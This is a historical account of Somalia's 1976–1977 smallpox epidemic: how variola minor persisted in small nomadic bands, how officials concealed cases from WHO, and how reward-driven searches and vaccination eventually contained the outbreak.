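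A band of 40 herders is far below any plausible threshold for sustaining smallpox. It would have only a birth or two a year, so the disease was bound to die out within it eventually. But the theory does not predict how long that would take, or whether somebody would carry the infection to another band first. Low density can even prolong an epidemic. The epidemiologist Francis Black compared measles epidemics on islands of roughly similar population and found that they lasted longest where people lived furthest apart.

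Smallpox could persist among small groups of nomads because their movements connected them to a much larger population. Somalia alone had about 1.5 million nomads, and they mixed with farmers, townspeople and the herders of the Ogaden and northern Kenya. So few southern nomads were immune in 1976 that smallpox could have spread among them for years even if no more children had been born.

### Slow spread within a band

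In 1977 epidemiologists in Somalia found five bands of fewer than 100 people in which smallpox had lasted three months or more. Containment teams stopped the outbreaks in two of these bands, of 35 and 98 people, which might otherwise have lasted longer.

| People in the band | Cases | Days from first case to last | Cases per two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 14 | 163 | 1.2 |
| 44 | 19 | 155 | 1.7 |
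| 35 | 24 | 152 | 2.2 |
| 98 | 20 | 106 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 23 | 95 | 3.4 |

The band of 44 was the Mandeelo group, which herded in the Bakool region near the Ethiopian border. Stanley Foster, an epidemiologist who had advised the programme in Bangladesh, and Abdul Gadir El Sid, a Sudanese sanitarian, traced its movements from June 1976 to August 1977. It stayed within an area of about 70 by 35 kilometres. Its first case appeared in February 1977, and another 18 people fell ill over the next five months. Henderson's text gives 44 people, seven of them vaccinated, which leaves 37 who could catch the disease. The map printed with it gives 46 people, 34 of them unvaccinated, but the difference does not affect the argument.

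A generation of infection takes about two weeks, so 155 days allows roughly 11 generations. The 19 cases therefore amount to one or two per generation, as Foster and El Sid observed. If each patient had instead infected four others, the first would have led to four more cases after two weeks and another 16 after four weeks, making 21 in all. The remaining 16 of the 37 susceptible people would have fallen ill by about the sixth week, and the outbreak would have ended with nobody left to infect. Slow spread kept smallpox in the band for 22 weeks, and about half of the susceptible people never caught it.

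The reason the disease spread so slowly is less clear. In one large Brazilian study, 69% of unvaccinated people who shared a household with a variola minor patient caught the disease, so it could spread much faster at close quarters. The families in a band presumably slept in separate huts. The men and older boys were often away with the animals, and the young men who herded camels travelled especially far. A herder who was away during one patient's infectious week could return still susceptible and catch smallpox from a later patient. This would fit the slow spread, but the case counts alone cannot confirm it.

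The persistence of smallpox in small Somali bands was less new than it seemed at the time. Henderson thought that variola minor behaved differently in Somalia from elsewhere, but epidemiologists in western Africa had already seen smallpox persist for six or more generations of transmission in groups of about 200 people. In a village of 300 people in Benin, an outbreak in 1967 lasted from May to August, spreading mostly from one house to the next, and stopped while many people were still susceptible.

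The five bands were extreme cases, since staff singled out their outbreaks for their length from the 947 recorded in 1977. But long outbreaks were common before the emergency programme began. Of 90 outbreaks that started between January and March, 35 lasted more than 60 days. This share is probably too high, because a short outbreak in January could easily have ended before anyone looked for it. A better estimate may now be possible because Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, transcribed WHO's handwritten list of 3,255 cases, with a date of rash for nearly all of them and an outbreak number for most. Their dataset does not include vaccination histories, so it can't be used to work out how many people in each band were immune.

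### From one band to the next

A long outbreak gave people more time to carry smallpox out of the band. Bands often split into smaller groups to move more easily, and families left one band to join another. Fewer than a quarter of bands stayed in one place for more than a week. Each band had scouts who looked for rain, and when a scout reported some, the whole band might travel 50 kilometres or more over several days. A person infected a week earlier would feel well on the journey and fall ill at the new camp.

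Customs also helped smallpox spread. Herders visited the sick, and some bands hid their patients because other bands used to shun anyone with smallpox when the severe form was circulating. Shunning would have slowed the spread, but only if people knew which bands were infected. Variolation probably played little part, since staff found no sign of it in Somalia during the 1970s.

The length of an outbreak could decide whether smallpox persisted. Suppose an infected band had a one-in-twenty chance each week of passing smallpox to another band. A six-week outbreak would infect 0.3 other bands on average, so the chain of infection would soon end, while a 22-week outbreak would infect 1.1, just enough on average to keep it going. These odds are invented, and the calculation ignores that a fast outbreak has more patients each week. But bands met only from time to time, at a well or on fresh grazing,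 so six weeks might pass without a meeting, while five months would include many moves and usually a change of season.

In *The last smallpox outbreaks in the world*, Hanson (2024) describes a chain of this kind in the Gedo region, where he worked for WHO. In September 1977 his team found smallpox in three settlements of semi-settled herders near the town of Baardheere. It had been passing between family groups since at least the beginning of August, probably since July. Hanson's predecessor had visited the settlements and mistaken the disease for chickenpox. It spread to two more settlements, with one case in each, before isolating the patients ended the outbreak. There were 18 cases in all.

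### What had changed since the 1960s

Somali nomads also moved about and visited one another in the 1960s. Henderson explains the difference by pointing out that by the mid-1970s there were more of them and they spent more time crowded together. Drought in 1974 and 1975 drove an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people out of the Ethiopian Ogaden, many of them into relief camps in Somalia and the French territory that became Djibouti. Somalia reported 19 imported cases between January 1975 and February 1976, many in these camps.

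Herders also moved into the farmland between the Juba and Shebele rivers, the most fertile and crowded part of the country and the centre of the epidemic. Some worked seasonally on banana and sugar-cane plantations. In 1975 the government began resettling at least 100,000 nomads in southern farming areas. Some herders already farmed for part of the year. When the rains brought tsetse flies and other insects to the riverbanks, herders living between the rivers scattered across the surrounding countryside.

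In March 1977 more than 15,000 people attended a 15-day religious festival in the south of Bakool. That area and the adjoining district of Baidoa became the worst affected in the country, and about 4% of their inhabitants caught smallpox. Cases also rose as the March rains began and the herders moved more, though the search for cases was also growing.

The guerrilla war that preceded Somalia's invasion of the Ogaden is a more plausible cause of the epidemic than the refugees Henderson also mentions, because the fighting brought growing numbers of guerrillas and nomads back and forth across the border. Refugees from the war between Somalia and Ethiopia cannot explain how the epidemic began, since the Somali army invaded in July 1977, a month after the epidemic peaked.

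Villagers and townspeople also spread smallpox. Of the 75 places where staff recorded its first appearance between January and March 1977, only nine had fewer than 100 inhabitants. In July, 87 of the 123 newly affected places were that small. By the beginning of August, according to Hanson, the disease was spreading mainly between small nomadic groups. Villages were easier to find than camps, so the early figures probably exaggerate the villages' share, but they still make it doubtful that nomads alone sustained the epidemic. Traffic between camps, villages and plantations probably sustained it, and it persisted longest in the camps.

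### A vaccination campaign that missed most nomads

This movement mattered because few of the herders were immune. In August 1975 the director of Somalia's smallpox programme told Ethiopian staff that 85% of the population had been successfully vaccinated. Evidence from 1977 suggested the true figure was 60–80% at best among settled people and 10–20% among nomads in the south.

The settled and nomadic populations were about equal in size. If 70% of settled people and 15% of nomads were immune, the national average was about 42%. Even if every settled person had been immune, the average would have been only about 58%.

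Nomads were also more vulnerable than the national average suggests. If a patient would infect two others in a population with no immunity, the same patient would infect an average of 0.6 others where 70% of people are immune, and the outbreak would soon die out. Where only 15% are immune, the patient would infect an average of 1.7 others, and the outbreak would grow. Vaccinating more villagers would have raised the national figure but done little to protect nomads, who spent most of their time with other nomads.

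The gap went back to the original plan, which a WHO consultant drew up in 1968. Vaccinators would go from village to village and house to house for three years, and would simply vaccinate any nomads they found at a water-hole or met on the way. The campaign started in August 1969 in Mogadishu, where 33 workers took nearly six months to cover the city. Twenty vaccinators then began work along the Kenyan border and 12 in the north. Cholera interrupted them from November 1970 to June 1971, but by the beginning of 1974 they had toured the country twice. WHO spent about $147,000 on the programme from 1969 to 1974.

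The teams broke up during 1974, and their members went to work in a literacy campaign and then in relief camps. At the end of 1975 two teams of four people resumed vaccination near the northern and southern borders. They could visit less than a third of the country in a year.

Khan and colleagues report that the campaign aimed for at least 80% coverage, and they attribute its uneven results to civil unrest, remote areas and the nomads' way of life. Hanson adds that many people resisted vaccination. But when searchers brought vaccine to the camps in 1977, nomads in most areas accepted it readily, although in some places they fled into the bush. Refusal alone can hardly explain coverage of 10–20%, since the plan also had no reliable way of reaching herders.

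The dose count made the campaign look much better than it was. By the end of 1974 vaccinators had recorded nearly 3.5 million vaccinations, slightly more than one for every person in Somalia. But teams that tour the same villages twice will vaccinate many of the same people twice. If every dose had gone to the settled half of the population, each settled person would have received about 2.2 doses and the nomads none. The plan called for regular checks on coverage, which might have exposed the problem, but staff never pursued them seriously.

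Surveys of vaccination scars could overstate how many nomads were immune. In October 1976, after the Mogadishu cases, searchers saw about 12,000 people in some 30 villages near the Ethiopian border and found scars on 74% of them. They also saw 1,200 nomads at watering-places, 68% of whom had been vaccinated. The next year, staff often found that as few as 10% of nomads were immune. Some of the difference may have been real, because the small teams of 1975 and 1976 had worked near the borders. But the searchers had also looked for nomads at watering-places, as the vaccinators had before them, so herders who seldom came there were likely to miss both the vaccine and the survey.

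## Exposing a concealed epidemic: Somalia, 1976 to March 1977

Somalia reported no smallpox from March to late September 1976. These reports were weak evidence that the country was free of the disease, because very few people were looking for cases and officials were suppressing the ones they knew about. WHO did not discover how much they had hidden until March 1977, when smallpox had already spread across the south.

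### Reports that looked too good

WHO's smallpox unit had begun to doubt Somalia's figures in 1975. Between October 1972 and February 1976 the country acknowledged 38 imported cases, all supposedly from Ethiopia. It acknowledged only four secondary cases, those caught from a known earlier patient, and all four were in one household. Henderson remarks in *Somalia and Djibouti* that no other country had found and contained imported cases so quickly, yet Somalia had no organized system for finding them.

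A rough calculation shows how unlikely this record was. If four out of five imported patients would have infected nobody, the chance that no more than one of the 38 would pass on the disease is about 1 in 460. The four-in-five assumption is generous for a country where few nomads were immune. Some of the patients arrived together, so the true odds were probably less extreme.

The French territory that became Djibouti should have contained imported cases better than Somalia did, because it vaccinated its people every three years and had 450 health workers for about 240,000 people. Yet it reported 131 cases between November 1971 and July 1976, and believed that only 16 of them were imported. A single outbreak, mostly in Djibouti City, accounted for 104 of them. Even without that outbreak, 13 imported cases led to 14 others.

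The dates Somali officials gave WHO were just as odd. They supplied the dates of rash and detection for 30 cases, and claimed to have detected 20 within three days of the rash. Experienced doctors had trouble recognizing smallpox so early, and countries with good surveillance rarely found a patient until a week or more after the illness began. WHO also first heard of some cases from an embassy in Mogadishu, and the Somali government officially reported these cases only after WHO asked.

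WHO knew that governments sometimes hid smallpox. According to *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980*, WHO had wrongly listed Iran as free of endemic smallpox from 1970 to 1972, and Iraq from 1971 to 1972, because both governments suppressed reports. The disease spread from Iran to neighbouring countries and eventually to Europe. Local officials also hid outbreaks. Henderson told the Lasker Foundation that the staff of one district in southern India did so until a WHO epidemiologist traced a case in another state back to the district.

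### Why WHO did not go and look

On 23 February 1976 Henderson wrote to WHO's regional smallpox adviser in Alexandria, with a copy to its smallpox adviser in Somalia, about four imported cases that Somalia had reported within a few weeks. He saw "a very real risk that Somalia might become epidemic" just as Ethiopia was coming under control. Botswana had become reinfected in the same way when South Africa was having its last cases. In this and other letters he asked for more information about the cases and explained how to investigate and contain them. But nobody from headquarters went to check, and the reports stopped after February.

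Henderson explains that his staff were occupied with the last phase of the work in Ethiopia and with preparations for certification in many other countries. Somalia appeared to be free of smallpox, and most of his colleagues still believed that the disease could not last among desert nomads. The embassy, whose reports had been fairly prompt and accurate, had also stopped sending news of cases.

The government, the embassy and WHO's own adviser in Mogadishu therefore seemed to agree, but they were weaker evidence than they appeared. Diplomats might hear about a patient in the capital or a relief camp, but were unlikely to hear about one in a herders' camp in the bush. The adviser learned of the smallpox in Somalia sometime in 1976 but, like the government, kept quiet about it, so the adviser's silence was not evidence that the country was free of the disease. A few days' visit to the south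 by someone from outside the country would have been a much better test, if the government had allowed it.

### Two specimens from Mogadishu

WHO's field staff later received reports that hospitals in Somalia had been admitting suspected smallpox patients since June 1976. There were also less definite reports of sizeable outbreaks earlier in the year. On 14 September Somali staff decided to send WHO specimens from two patients for testing. Henderson thinks three events led to this decision.

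The first was a letter he had written on 30 August, three weeks after the last known case in Ethiopia. It told the regional office, with a copy to Mogadishu, that WHO's Director-General hoped to announce as early as late October that no known smallpox remained in the world. The Director-General might do so at the United Nations General Assembly, together with the Secretary-General. This gave officials who were hiding cases a deadline, because an outbreak in Somalia that came to light after the announcement would be far more embarrassing than one reported before it.

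On 8 September, Bert van Ramshorst, the WHO epidemiologist working in the Ethiopian Ogaden, crossed into Somalia. Border police detained him, and the security authorities took him to Mogadishu that night. No one told the senior United Nations official in the country for several days. WHO's adviser arranged for van Ramshorst to meet the Minister of Health, and his enthusiasm for the work impressed the minister. The adviser reported on 16 September that Somali health officials appreciated for the first time how much effort was going into the programme across the border. If Ethiopia was free of smallpox, they could no longer assume that any cases in Somalia would look like a minor extension of an Ethiopian problem.

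The third event was the appearance of smallpox in the capital, where it was harder to hide. The dates fit Henderson's explanation, but it is his reconstruction, and no Somali official confirms it in his chapter.

On 27 September the reference laboratory in Atlanta found poxvirus in both specimens. Henderson cabled Mogadishu that smallpox was virtually certain and that this could be the world's last focus. He asked staff to vaccinate everyone who had met the patients and to find out where the two had been during the period when they must have caught the disease. Arita left for Somalia on the first available flight.

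By the end of the month five patients, aged between 16 and 70, were in an isolation hospital in Mogadishu. Arita and Somali staff questioned them repeatedly. All five said they had been living in one of two desert areas of Ethiopia, had walked to the border 8 to 10 days before they fell ill, and had then taken a bus 400 kilometres to the capital. On that timing, they would have caught smallpox in Ethiopia shortly before leaving. Their account was believable because guerrilla fighting had kept search teams out of that province until August.

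Arita went to the border to pass these details to WHO's staff on the Ethiopian side. Eight Ethiopian sanitarians, five WHO epidemiologists and 150 searchers, with helicopters and a small plane, then searched the area repeatedly for six months. They found no sign of smallpox there after July. Henderson calls the search futile because the disease was already established inside Somalia. He does not explain why all five patients gave accounts that pointed to Ethiopia.

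### Why officials kept quiet

Somali staff hoped to stamp out the disease before anyone abroad heard of it. Henderson lists this among the three mistakes that led to the epidemic, and says they thought the problem was minor. They had little experience to judge by, since Somalia had been almost free of smallpox for more than a decade. Because they were keeping the outbreak secret, they also could not ask WHO for experienced epidemiologists.

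Rivalry with Ethiopia made it more painful for Somalia to admit to its epidemic. Smallpox staff from the two countries met periodically at border posts. As political tension grew, these meetings became bitter, and each side doubted the quality of the other's programme. In September the Somali staff did not believe that Ethiopia was free of smallpox. They had reason to be sceptical, because Ethiopia had neglected the Ogaden until that year, and Henderson accepts that some Somali criticism of the work there was justified.

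His chapter records the Somali side of the argument mainly through WHO's correspondence. On 11 November WHO's representative in Mogadishu told the regional director that the authorities resented that Ethiopia had been declared free of smallpox at almost the same time as Somalia was named the last infected country. They saw this as "some kind of international conspiracy" and the arrival of so many WHO experts as bad publicity. Three days later the Minister of Health told the Director-General that Somalia would not have had the problem if Ethiopia had acted prudently. The minister had a point about the source, though this did not excuse hiding the disease. *The Completion of Global Certification*, a later chapter of the official history, describes the Ogaden as the route by which smallpox reached Somalia in 1976.

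Officials were not the only Somalis who felt the shame of being last. Ali Maow Maalin, the cook from Merca who had the last case, later worked in the campaign against polio. Gavi's *The world's last smallpox patient* reports that he wanted to help make sure that Somalia "would not be the last place with polio too". He had no part in the concealment, so his words are evidence only of how one Somali felt about living with the label afterwards.

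Military secrecy may have been another motive. Somalia was training guerrillas near the border, so its government had reason to keep foreigners out of that region regardless of smallpox. Henderson says political problems inhibited surveillance but does not separate the army's concerns from the health ministry's.

The conduct of WHO's own adviser is harder to understand. Henderson says that the adviser knew smallpox had become established and accepted the argument that staff could contain a minor problem without reporting it. In November and December 1976, the adviser and a regional medical officer confirmed an outbreak of 17 cases but did not report it officially. By then, other WHO epidemiologists were in Mogadishu trying to find out whether smallpox was present elsewhere in the country. An adviser who needed the government's cooperation every day may have come to share its outlook, but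 this is a guess. Henderson does not name the adviser or give the adviser's explanation.

### One hospital, two registers

WHO's epidemiologists knew how to contain an outbreak in a city, but Somali officials would not let them accompany local staff to patients' homes or question patients in the hospital. Vaccinators worked only by day, when most adults were out. The authorities also rejected WHO's proposal to reward anyone who reported a case.

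The Somali staff did make large efforts themselves. On the nights of 18 and 25 October, some 2,000 people, including police, searched Mogadishu house by house, while 60 programme workers covered the northern part of the city, where the first cases had been. Other teams searched a strip 500 kilometres long and 100 kilometres wide along the Ethiopian border. The nomads they met at watering-places all denied having seen smallpox in at least two years. From 28 October to 15 November, vaccinators worked through the whole capital.

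By the end of October Somalia had reported 20 cases, and staff had traced the source of infection for only 10 of them. In November the country reported nine new cases, and staff traced eight to a known source. WHO's staff began to hope that the outbreak was ending.

The hospital admitted smallpox patients to two parts of the building, and officials reported the cases from only one. The official register listed 34 patients for 1976, while an unofficial register, which WHO did not see until 1978, listed more than 500. The official figure covered at most about one patient in fifteen, and the encouraging drop in November may have reflected only a change in where the hospital put patients. Henderson's own table of yearly cases still gives only 39 for all of Somalia in 1976, so it leaves out the hidden patients.

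The outside world got an even more hopeful picture. On 18 October, *Lost smallpox?* (1976), in New Zealand's The Press, reported five cases among nomads in Ethiopia and Somalia and said that health workers were looking for the source. Henderson gave the Lasker Foundation audience the same number that autumn, called containment "rapid and thorough" and said that 57 days had passed since the last patient fell ill. If he was counting from 23 September, when the latest of the first five patients became ill, he was speaking in about the third week of November, by which time Somalia had officially reported at least 20 cases. The discrepancy is hard to explain, since he later wrote that messages passed daily between Geneva and Mogadishu.

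*Smallpox eradication*, a summary of the global campaign, counted one small focus and two known active cases in December 1976. Those figures were based on what WHO had been told. The unreported outbreak of 17 cases occurred at about the same time.

### Bargaining for a search

WHO wanted to search the five other administrative regions of southern Somalia, where nobody had yet looked systematically. Its staff and their Somali colleagues drew up a plan that needed ten more vehicles and $350,000. The Director-General approved the money on 11 November. He said that if the search found no hidden outbreaks, he would announce in January that the world's last foci of smallpox were gone.

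The Minister of Health promised to spare no effort and asked for $2 million. WHO's staff thought this exorbitant, and it was far more than WHO then had for smallpox work anywhere. WHO had spent less than $99,000 on the whole Somalia programme that year. In 1977 it spent $2.2 million there, but the epidemic had been growing while the two sides argued, so this does not show that a search in November would have needed $2 million. Still, the minister may have known better than WHO how much smallpox there was.

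The government did not give permission for the search. In early December WHO sent Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet doctor who had advised African smallpox programmes and was now one of its Assistant Directors-General. Shortly before he arrived, the government let WHO's epidemiologists visit each southern region for one day, and it later allowed similar visits in the north. One day was far too short for a search, but the epidemiologists could talk to regional health officials, all of whom denied that there was any smallpox.

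Ladnyi won WHO's staff better access within the capital. They could now visit the hospital regularly with Somali colleagues and investigate cases throughout the city, and in January vaccinators began working at night as well as by day. The last reported case in Mogadishu came on 17 January 1977, and repeated night searches in January and February found no others. The minister still insisted on $2 million before any search of the countryside could begin. The official history, which Ladnyi and Henderson helped write, describes the bargaining from WHO's side.

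The deadlock ended on 21 January. During a session of WHO's Executive Board in Geneva, the Director-General and the regional director, along with Ladnyi and members of the smallpox unit, met privately with the board member from Somalia, who agreed to a search of the south beginning in late March. Six more WHO epidemiologists would help run it, and WHO would pay the $350,000 it had offered in November.

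Henderson does not say why the larger demand disappeared. Privacy probably helped, because the Somali representative could agree without answering an accusation in front of other governments. The search would also be part of a joint effort by Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Sudan to confirm that smallpox was gone, so it would not single Somalia out. The government also asked that searchers not document cases and outbreaks from before the search began. This made cooperation less embarrassing for the officials who had hidden them, but it left much of the evidence of how the epidemic started unrecorded, and nobody has been able to date its beginning.

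In February Abdullahi Deria, a Somali doctor who had just returned from a course in tropical medicine abroad, took over the national programme. He and Ehsan Shafa of WHO at once began to plan the search. They decided to offer 200 Somali shillings, about $32, to anyone who reported a case, the kind of reward the authorities had refused in the autumn. Neither expected to find many outbreaks. WHO's staff knew of only 39 patients in the Mogadishu hospital, although everyone realized there had been some others.

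### The case without a source

On 30 January 1977 health workers in Kenya discovered an outbreak in a village in Mandera district, near the Somali border. A young man had come home from a religious school in Mogadishu and fallen ill on 26 December. He infected his sister and her three children, then went back to Somalia while still ill. Nobody in the village knew where he had gone. Teams looked for him in and around Mogadishu and in a town 80 kilometres to the north, but found neither him nor any smallpox. Hanson writes that the young man had recently stayed in Jowhar, a town in the Middle Shabelle region. According to the CDC, Kenya's last patient fell ill on 5 February.

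Arita and Wilfred Koinange, Kenya's director of health services, brought smallpox staff from the four countries together in Nairobi on 15 March to coordinate their searches. Somalia had reported no cases for eight weeks and Kenya none for more than five. Each delegation described its surveillance and hoped that smallpox had stopped spreading. A. I. Idris of Sudan was not convinced, because nobody had found a link between the Kenyan outbreak and the last known patients in Mogadishu. He argued that there must have been undetected cases and that the countries could not relax until they had identified the chains of infection.

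Idris could draw this conclusion without trusting anybody's reports, because every patient must have caught smallpox from another recent patient. The young man must have met someone infectious between about 9 and 19 December. If none of the known patients could have been that person, at least one patient was missing from the records. The young man had then returned to Somalia while infectious, and nobody knew whom he had met there.

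This proved that there were missing cases, but not that smallpox was still spreading in March. To last from mid-December until then, the chain of infection would have had to pass through about six generations, and it could have died out at any of them. Still, those who thought it had died out now had the burden of proving it.

WHO could have used the same reasoning earlier. By Hanson's count, staff in Mogadishu never found the source of infection for 13 of the 39 known patients. Each of those 13 cases also implied an unknown patient somewhere, but while investigators believed that the source was in Ethiopia, they took the cases as a reason to search there. The young man's illness was much harder to explain that way, because he had come from a school in Mogadishu and fell ill more than four months after the last known case in Ethiopia.

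The delegates agreed to search for six months, house by house and among nomads, and to give priority to the Ogaden. They would collect specimens from chickenpox patients as well as suspected smallpox patients, in case staff had confused the two diseases. They would also pass on rumours of outbreaks in one another's countries through WHO in Geneva. Somalia planned to use 300 searchers.

Shortly after the Somali delegation went home, Deria told WHO's advisers about two cases in Bakool, near the Ethiopian border. This was the first outbreak Somalia had officially reported outside Mogadishu. Local people said the first patient had been in an Ethiopian village two weeks earlier, but Ethiopian staff who went there found no evidence that the village had ever had smallpox. A few days later searchers found a case much further south, with no known source, and they found another on 24 March. By mid-April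 there were 29 cases.

Villagers told the searchers that there had also been outbreaks in the countryside in 1976. The Ministry of Health had now ordered its staff to report cases, but many people kept hiding them. Abdul Gadir El Sid, the Sudanese sanitarian who later helped to trace smallpox through a nomadic band, arrived in one village and saw several people with what looked like fresh smallpox scars. Everyone there denied having had any recent cases. El Sid took the wheel from his driver and deliberately drove the car into deep mud. A crowd came to help free it, and four of them had active smallpox.

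## Finding and containing cases among people on the move: Somalia, 1977

The search that Somalia had agreed to in January 1977 began in March with 138 field staff, who were soon finding more smallpox than they could contain. They planned to search the whole population of the south every six weeks, with a team of 6 to 10 people in each region, according to CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (1977). Its 3 June issue reported 192 outbreaks and 602 cases. Staff had detailed information on 54 of these outbreaks, but had discovered only 17 of the 54 within a week of the first patient's rash and could trace only 11 to another known outbreak. By Idris's reasoning in Nairobi, most of the other 43 must have started from patients nobody had found.

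Many of the affected places lay along the three main roads out of Mogadishu. Smallpox may have spread along these roads, but the searchers also travelled by road and had hardly begun to look in the bush, so they may have missed cases there.

### From a search to an emergency

Arita flew to Mogadishu in April and arranged for eight more WHO epidemiologists to join the seven already there. On 10 May Zdenek Jezek arrived to lead WHO's staff. Bohumir Kříž, a Czechoslovak epidemiologist who had worked in Asia, came with him and took charge of Bay, the worst-affected region. At the World Health Assembly that month, delegates worried about the autumn pilgrimage to Mecca, because variola minor was so mild that infected Somalis might make the journey and pass it to pilgrims from Asia and the rest of Africa.

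WHO was short of money for smallpox, and new vehicles would take at least a year to arrive from the factory. On 16 May its staff telephoned the United Nations Disaster Relief Office in Geneva, which was willing to appeal to donors if Somalia officially declared the epidemic a disaster beyond its means. Somalia did so two days later. The government had treated news of its outbreak as bad publicity in the autumn of 1976, but now it stood to gain vehicles, money and staff by describing the epidemic as fully as possible.

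The appeal went out on 27 May. Within a week five governments and the League of Red Cross Societies had given about $400,000 in cash and goods, and the total eventually reached $459,750. William Foege, who had developed surveillance and containment in Nigeria and now directed the American Center for Disease Control (CDC), lent five epidemiologists for three months.

Two airlines had stopped carrying freight to Somalia in May because they expected war, so Canada, Sweden and Britain provided aircraft. Between 4 and 14 June, four flights brought 16 vehicles and tons of camping equipment, tyres and spare parts. The vehicles came from the stocks of UNICEF, the British government and the Red Cross. France flew in three teams with two more vehicles. The programme had 19 vehicles in May, 11 of them more than five years old, and 50 by July.

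The number of field staff rose to 381 in April, 1,694 in May and 3,301 in June. Nearly all were Somalis, most of them hired locally. The programme could grow so quickly because much of the work required little schooling. Foster (1978), in *Participation of the Public in Global Smallpox Eradication*, describes villagers elsewhere learning in two or three hours to guard patients, list residents and vaccinate them. The Somali programme also trained 16 health assistants as regional epidemiologists, and the ruling party's secretaries found volunteers. The Minister of Health attended the senior staff's monthly meetings, and Arita flew in from Geneva for them.

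The government supplied petrol and let the teams travel anywhere in Somalia, but did not let them use radios. *Somalia and Djibouti* connects the ban with the invasion of the Ogaden, which the Somali army would begin in July. The programme had requested radios, and without them the office in Mogadishu had great trouble keeping in touch with the field. A team that found smallpox several days' walk from a road presumably had to send somebody back with the news.

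### Searching the bush

The plan was to search heavily infected areas twice a month, less affected areas once a month, and areas thought to be free of smallpox every other month. In villages and towns, the methods used in Asia worked well enough. A searcher carrying a photograph of a smallpox patient could visit 50 to 100 houses a day and also ask about cases at schools, markets and tea-shops.

Nomads had no fixed addresses. Their camps were small and hidden by tall scrub, and most moved within a week. Searchers had few usable maps, and the heavy rains of 1977 turned low ground into marsh and washed away roads. They had to carry tents, food and drinking water. Because of wild animals, they travelled in groups of at least two and built a thorn fence around their camp every night.

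At first the programme assigned each area of 10 to 15 square kilometres to a pair of searchers, a literate health worker and a nomad who knew the country. They looked for camps by asking in nearby villages, watching for the smoke of morning fires, and following tracks and fresh dung. This was simple to organise, but even a local herder often could not find every camp. Supervisors also had little means of checking whether a pair had searched its area. In northern India, checkers had been able to return to a village and ask whether anyone had come, but a Somali camp might have moved by the time a supervisor went back.

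In a method called "drop and move", a vehicle left two searchers at a point on a road, and they walked 50 to 150 kilometres across the desert to a known landmark, questioning every group they met. At the expected pace of 15 to 20 kilometres a day, this took between three and ten days. Since the searchers had to arrive at the other end, the programme could be more confident that somebody had crossed the area. But nobody could watch them on the way, and they could easily miss a camp a few kilometres off their path.

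As more staff became available, the programme developed the "criss-cross" search. Several teams spent three to five days crossing the same area in different directions, walking from one landmark to another each day. The landmarks were usually villages, and more than one team visited each on different days, so a later team could ask whether an earlier one had come. The crossing paths also gave searchers a second chance to meet a band that had moved. The method needed many people, which ruled it out in March. The cross-checks worked best at villages, so searches of the country between them were harder to verify.

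Kříž found that the best approach depended on how long herders stayed in one place. Where they settled for months, shopkeepers, headmen and local party members usually knew who was camping nearby. Patches of bush as small as 10 square kilometres had their own names, so a sketch map showing these names, the water-holes and the tallest trees was enough to direct a searcher to a camp. In places that herders used only briefly in the dry season, there were few villagers to ask. A paid guard at a water-hole could be extremely useful there, provided the guard was conscientious and water was scarce. Where there were many water-holes, a band could use another one.

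Markets, which had been the programme's best source of information in Ethiopia, were of little help in Somalia. In the bush, often only the women went to market, and they usually avoided telling searchers anything. In Bangladesh, by contrast, nearly every family sent someone to a weekly market, and Foster reports that teams routinely detected 80% of the outbreaks within a market's catchment area of 25 square miles.

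Searchers also gave the headman of each band a small card with the place and date of the visit. If another team met the band weeks later, the card showed where and when searchers had last questioned it. A band without a card had probably escaped the earlier search. The programme eventually printed a more durable version. But the card recorded only that a searcher had met the headman, so a family could still have hidden a sick child.

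In the Gedo region, where there was no map, Hanson gathered several camel herders and drew one from what they told him. They had names for every large tree, rock and hill, and could point from a given hill towards any of the others and say how long the walk would take. He used this rough map to assign areas to searchers and keep track of what they had covered. He replaced most of the searchers, young women who could read and write, with young herders who could not, and simplified the form so that they only had to tick off the places they visited. He thought the women could not work in the bush in their long dresses. He may have been right about the walking, but female searchers might have learned more than men from the women at the markets, and he does not mention trying this.

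He knew the country but still ran into trouble with local politics. The regional authorities told him to leave the government guest house without giving a reason. Weeks later, his driver explained that the hospital doctor who helped choose the searchers had picked mainly members of his own clan and left out the regional commissioner's clan. The army later called up the young men who had been working as searchers.

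Reports from searchers still needed checking, because chickenpox was common and looked like smallpox. Hanson once walked for 11 hours, overnight to avoid the heat, to see some children with a rash who turned out to have chickenpox.

### Paying people to report smallpox

In many areas, people seeking the 200-shilling reward reported two-thirds of the outbreaks, and searchers and officials found the rest. The reward was 40 times the daily wage that the programme paid a herder to guard a patient. According to Hanson, the camel herders who won it immediately bought a young camel.

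According to Khan and colleagues, informants were paid only for the first case reported from an outbreak, and only if they reported it within six weeks of the rash and a laboratory confirmed it. The health worker who verified the report also received 200 shillings. This second payment dealt with a problem that Foster describes in the global programme. When health workers reported smallpox, supervisors had punished them for failing to prevent it, and many workers had concluded that it was safest to report nothing.

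The reward also weakened a village's agreement to keep silent. El Sid had got past such a silence by driving his car into the mud, but once there was a reward, only one villager had to be willing to talk.

By late August, 77% of settled people and 70% of nomads in the survey areas knew about the reward, but Khan and colleagues report that it worked less well among the most mobile nomads. A herder could know about the reward and still be several days' walk from anyone who would take the report. The surveyors may also have met mainly the nomads who were easiest to find.

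The rule about laboratory confirmation is hard to reconcile with the number of outbreaks the reward is said to have revealed. In 1977 staff sent in 879 specimens, of which only 265 contained variola virus, yet the programme recorded 947 outbreaks. Either staff often paid on a clinical diagnosis alone, or many informants never received their money, or the two-thirds figure held in fewer places than the official history implies. The reward probably sped up reporting, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the number of searchers was rising at the same time.

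### Whether to vaccinate while searching

Somali and WHO staff argued repeatedly about whether searchers should offer vaccine to every nomad they met. The strategy of surveillance and containment called for vaccinating people around known patients. But few nomads were immune, and a team in the bush could not count on finding a band again. If searchers vaccinated everyone they met, smallpox would spread less easily within a band even when they had overlooked a patient.

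The objection to vaccination was that it could ruin the search for cases. In some areas nomads fled into the bush when the vaccinators came, so searchers could not examine them. Families with a sick child had particular reason to leave. In those areas the programme stopped vaccinating except where it had found an outbreak, and practice continued to vary from place to place.

The discovery that smallpox could last for months in a band of fewer than 100 people eventually settled the argument in favour of vaccinating wherever the programme searched. Any band that searchers missed might go on infecting others through the summer, so the programme could not concentrate on the outbreaks it found and leave the rest to burn out. The decision was a partial return to mass vaccination, except that vaccinators now walked to the camps.

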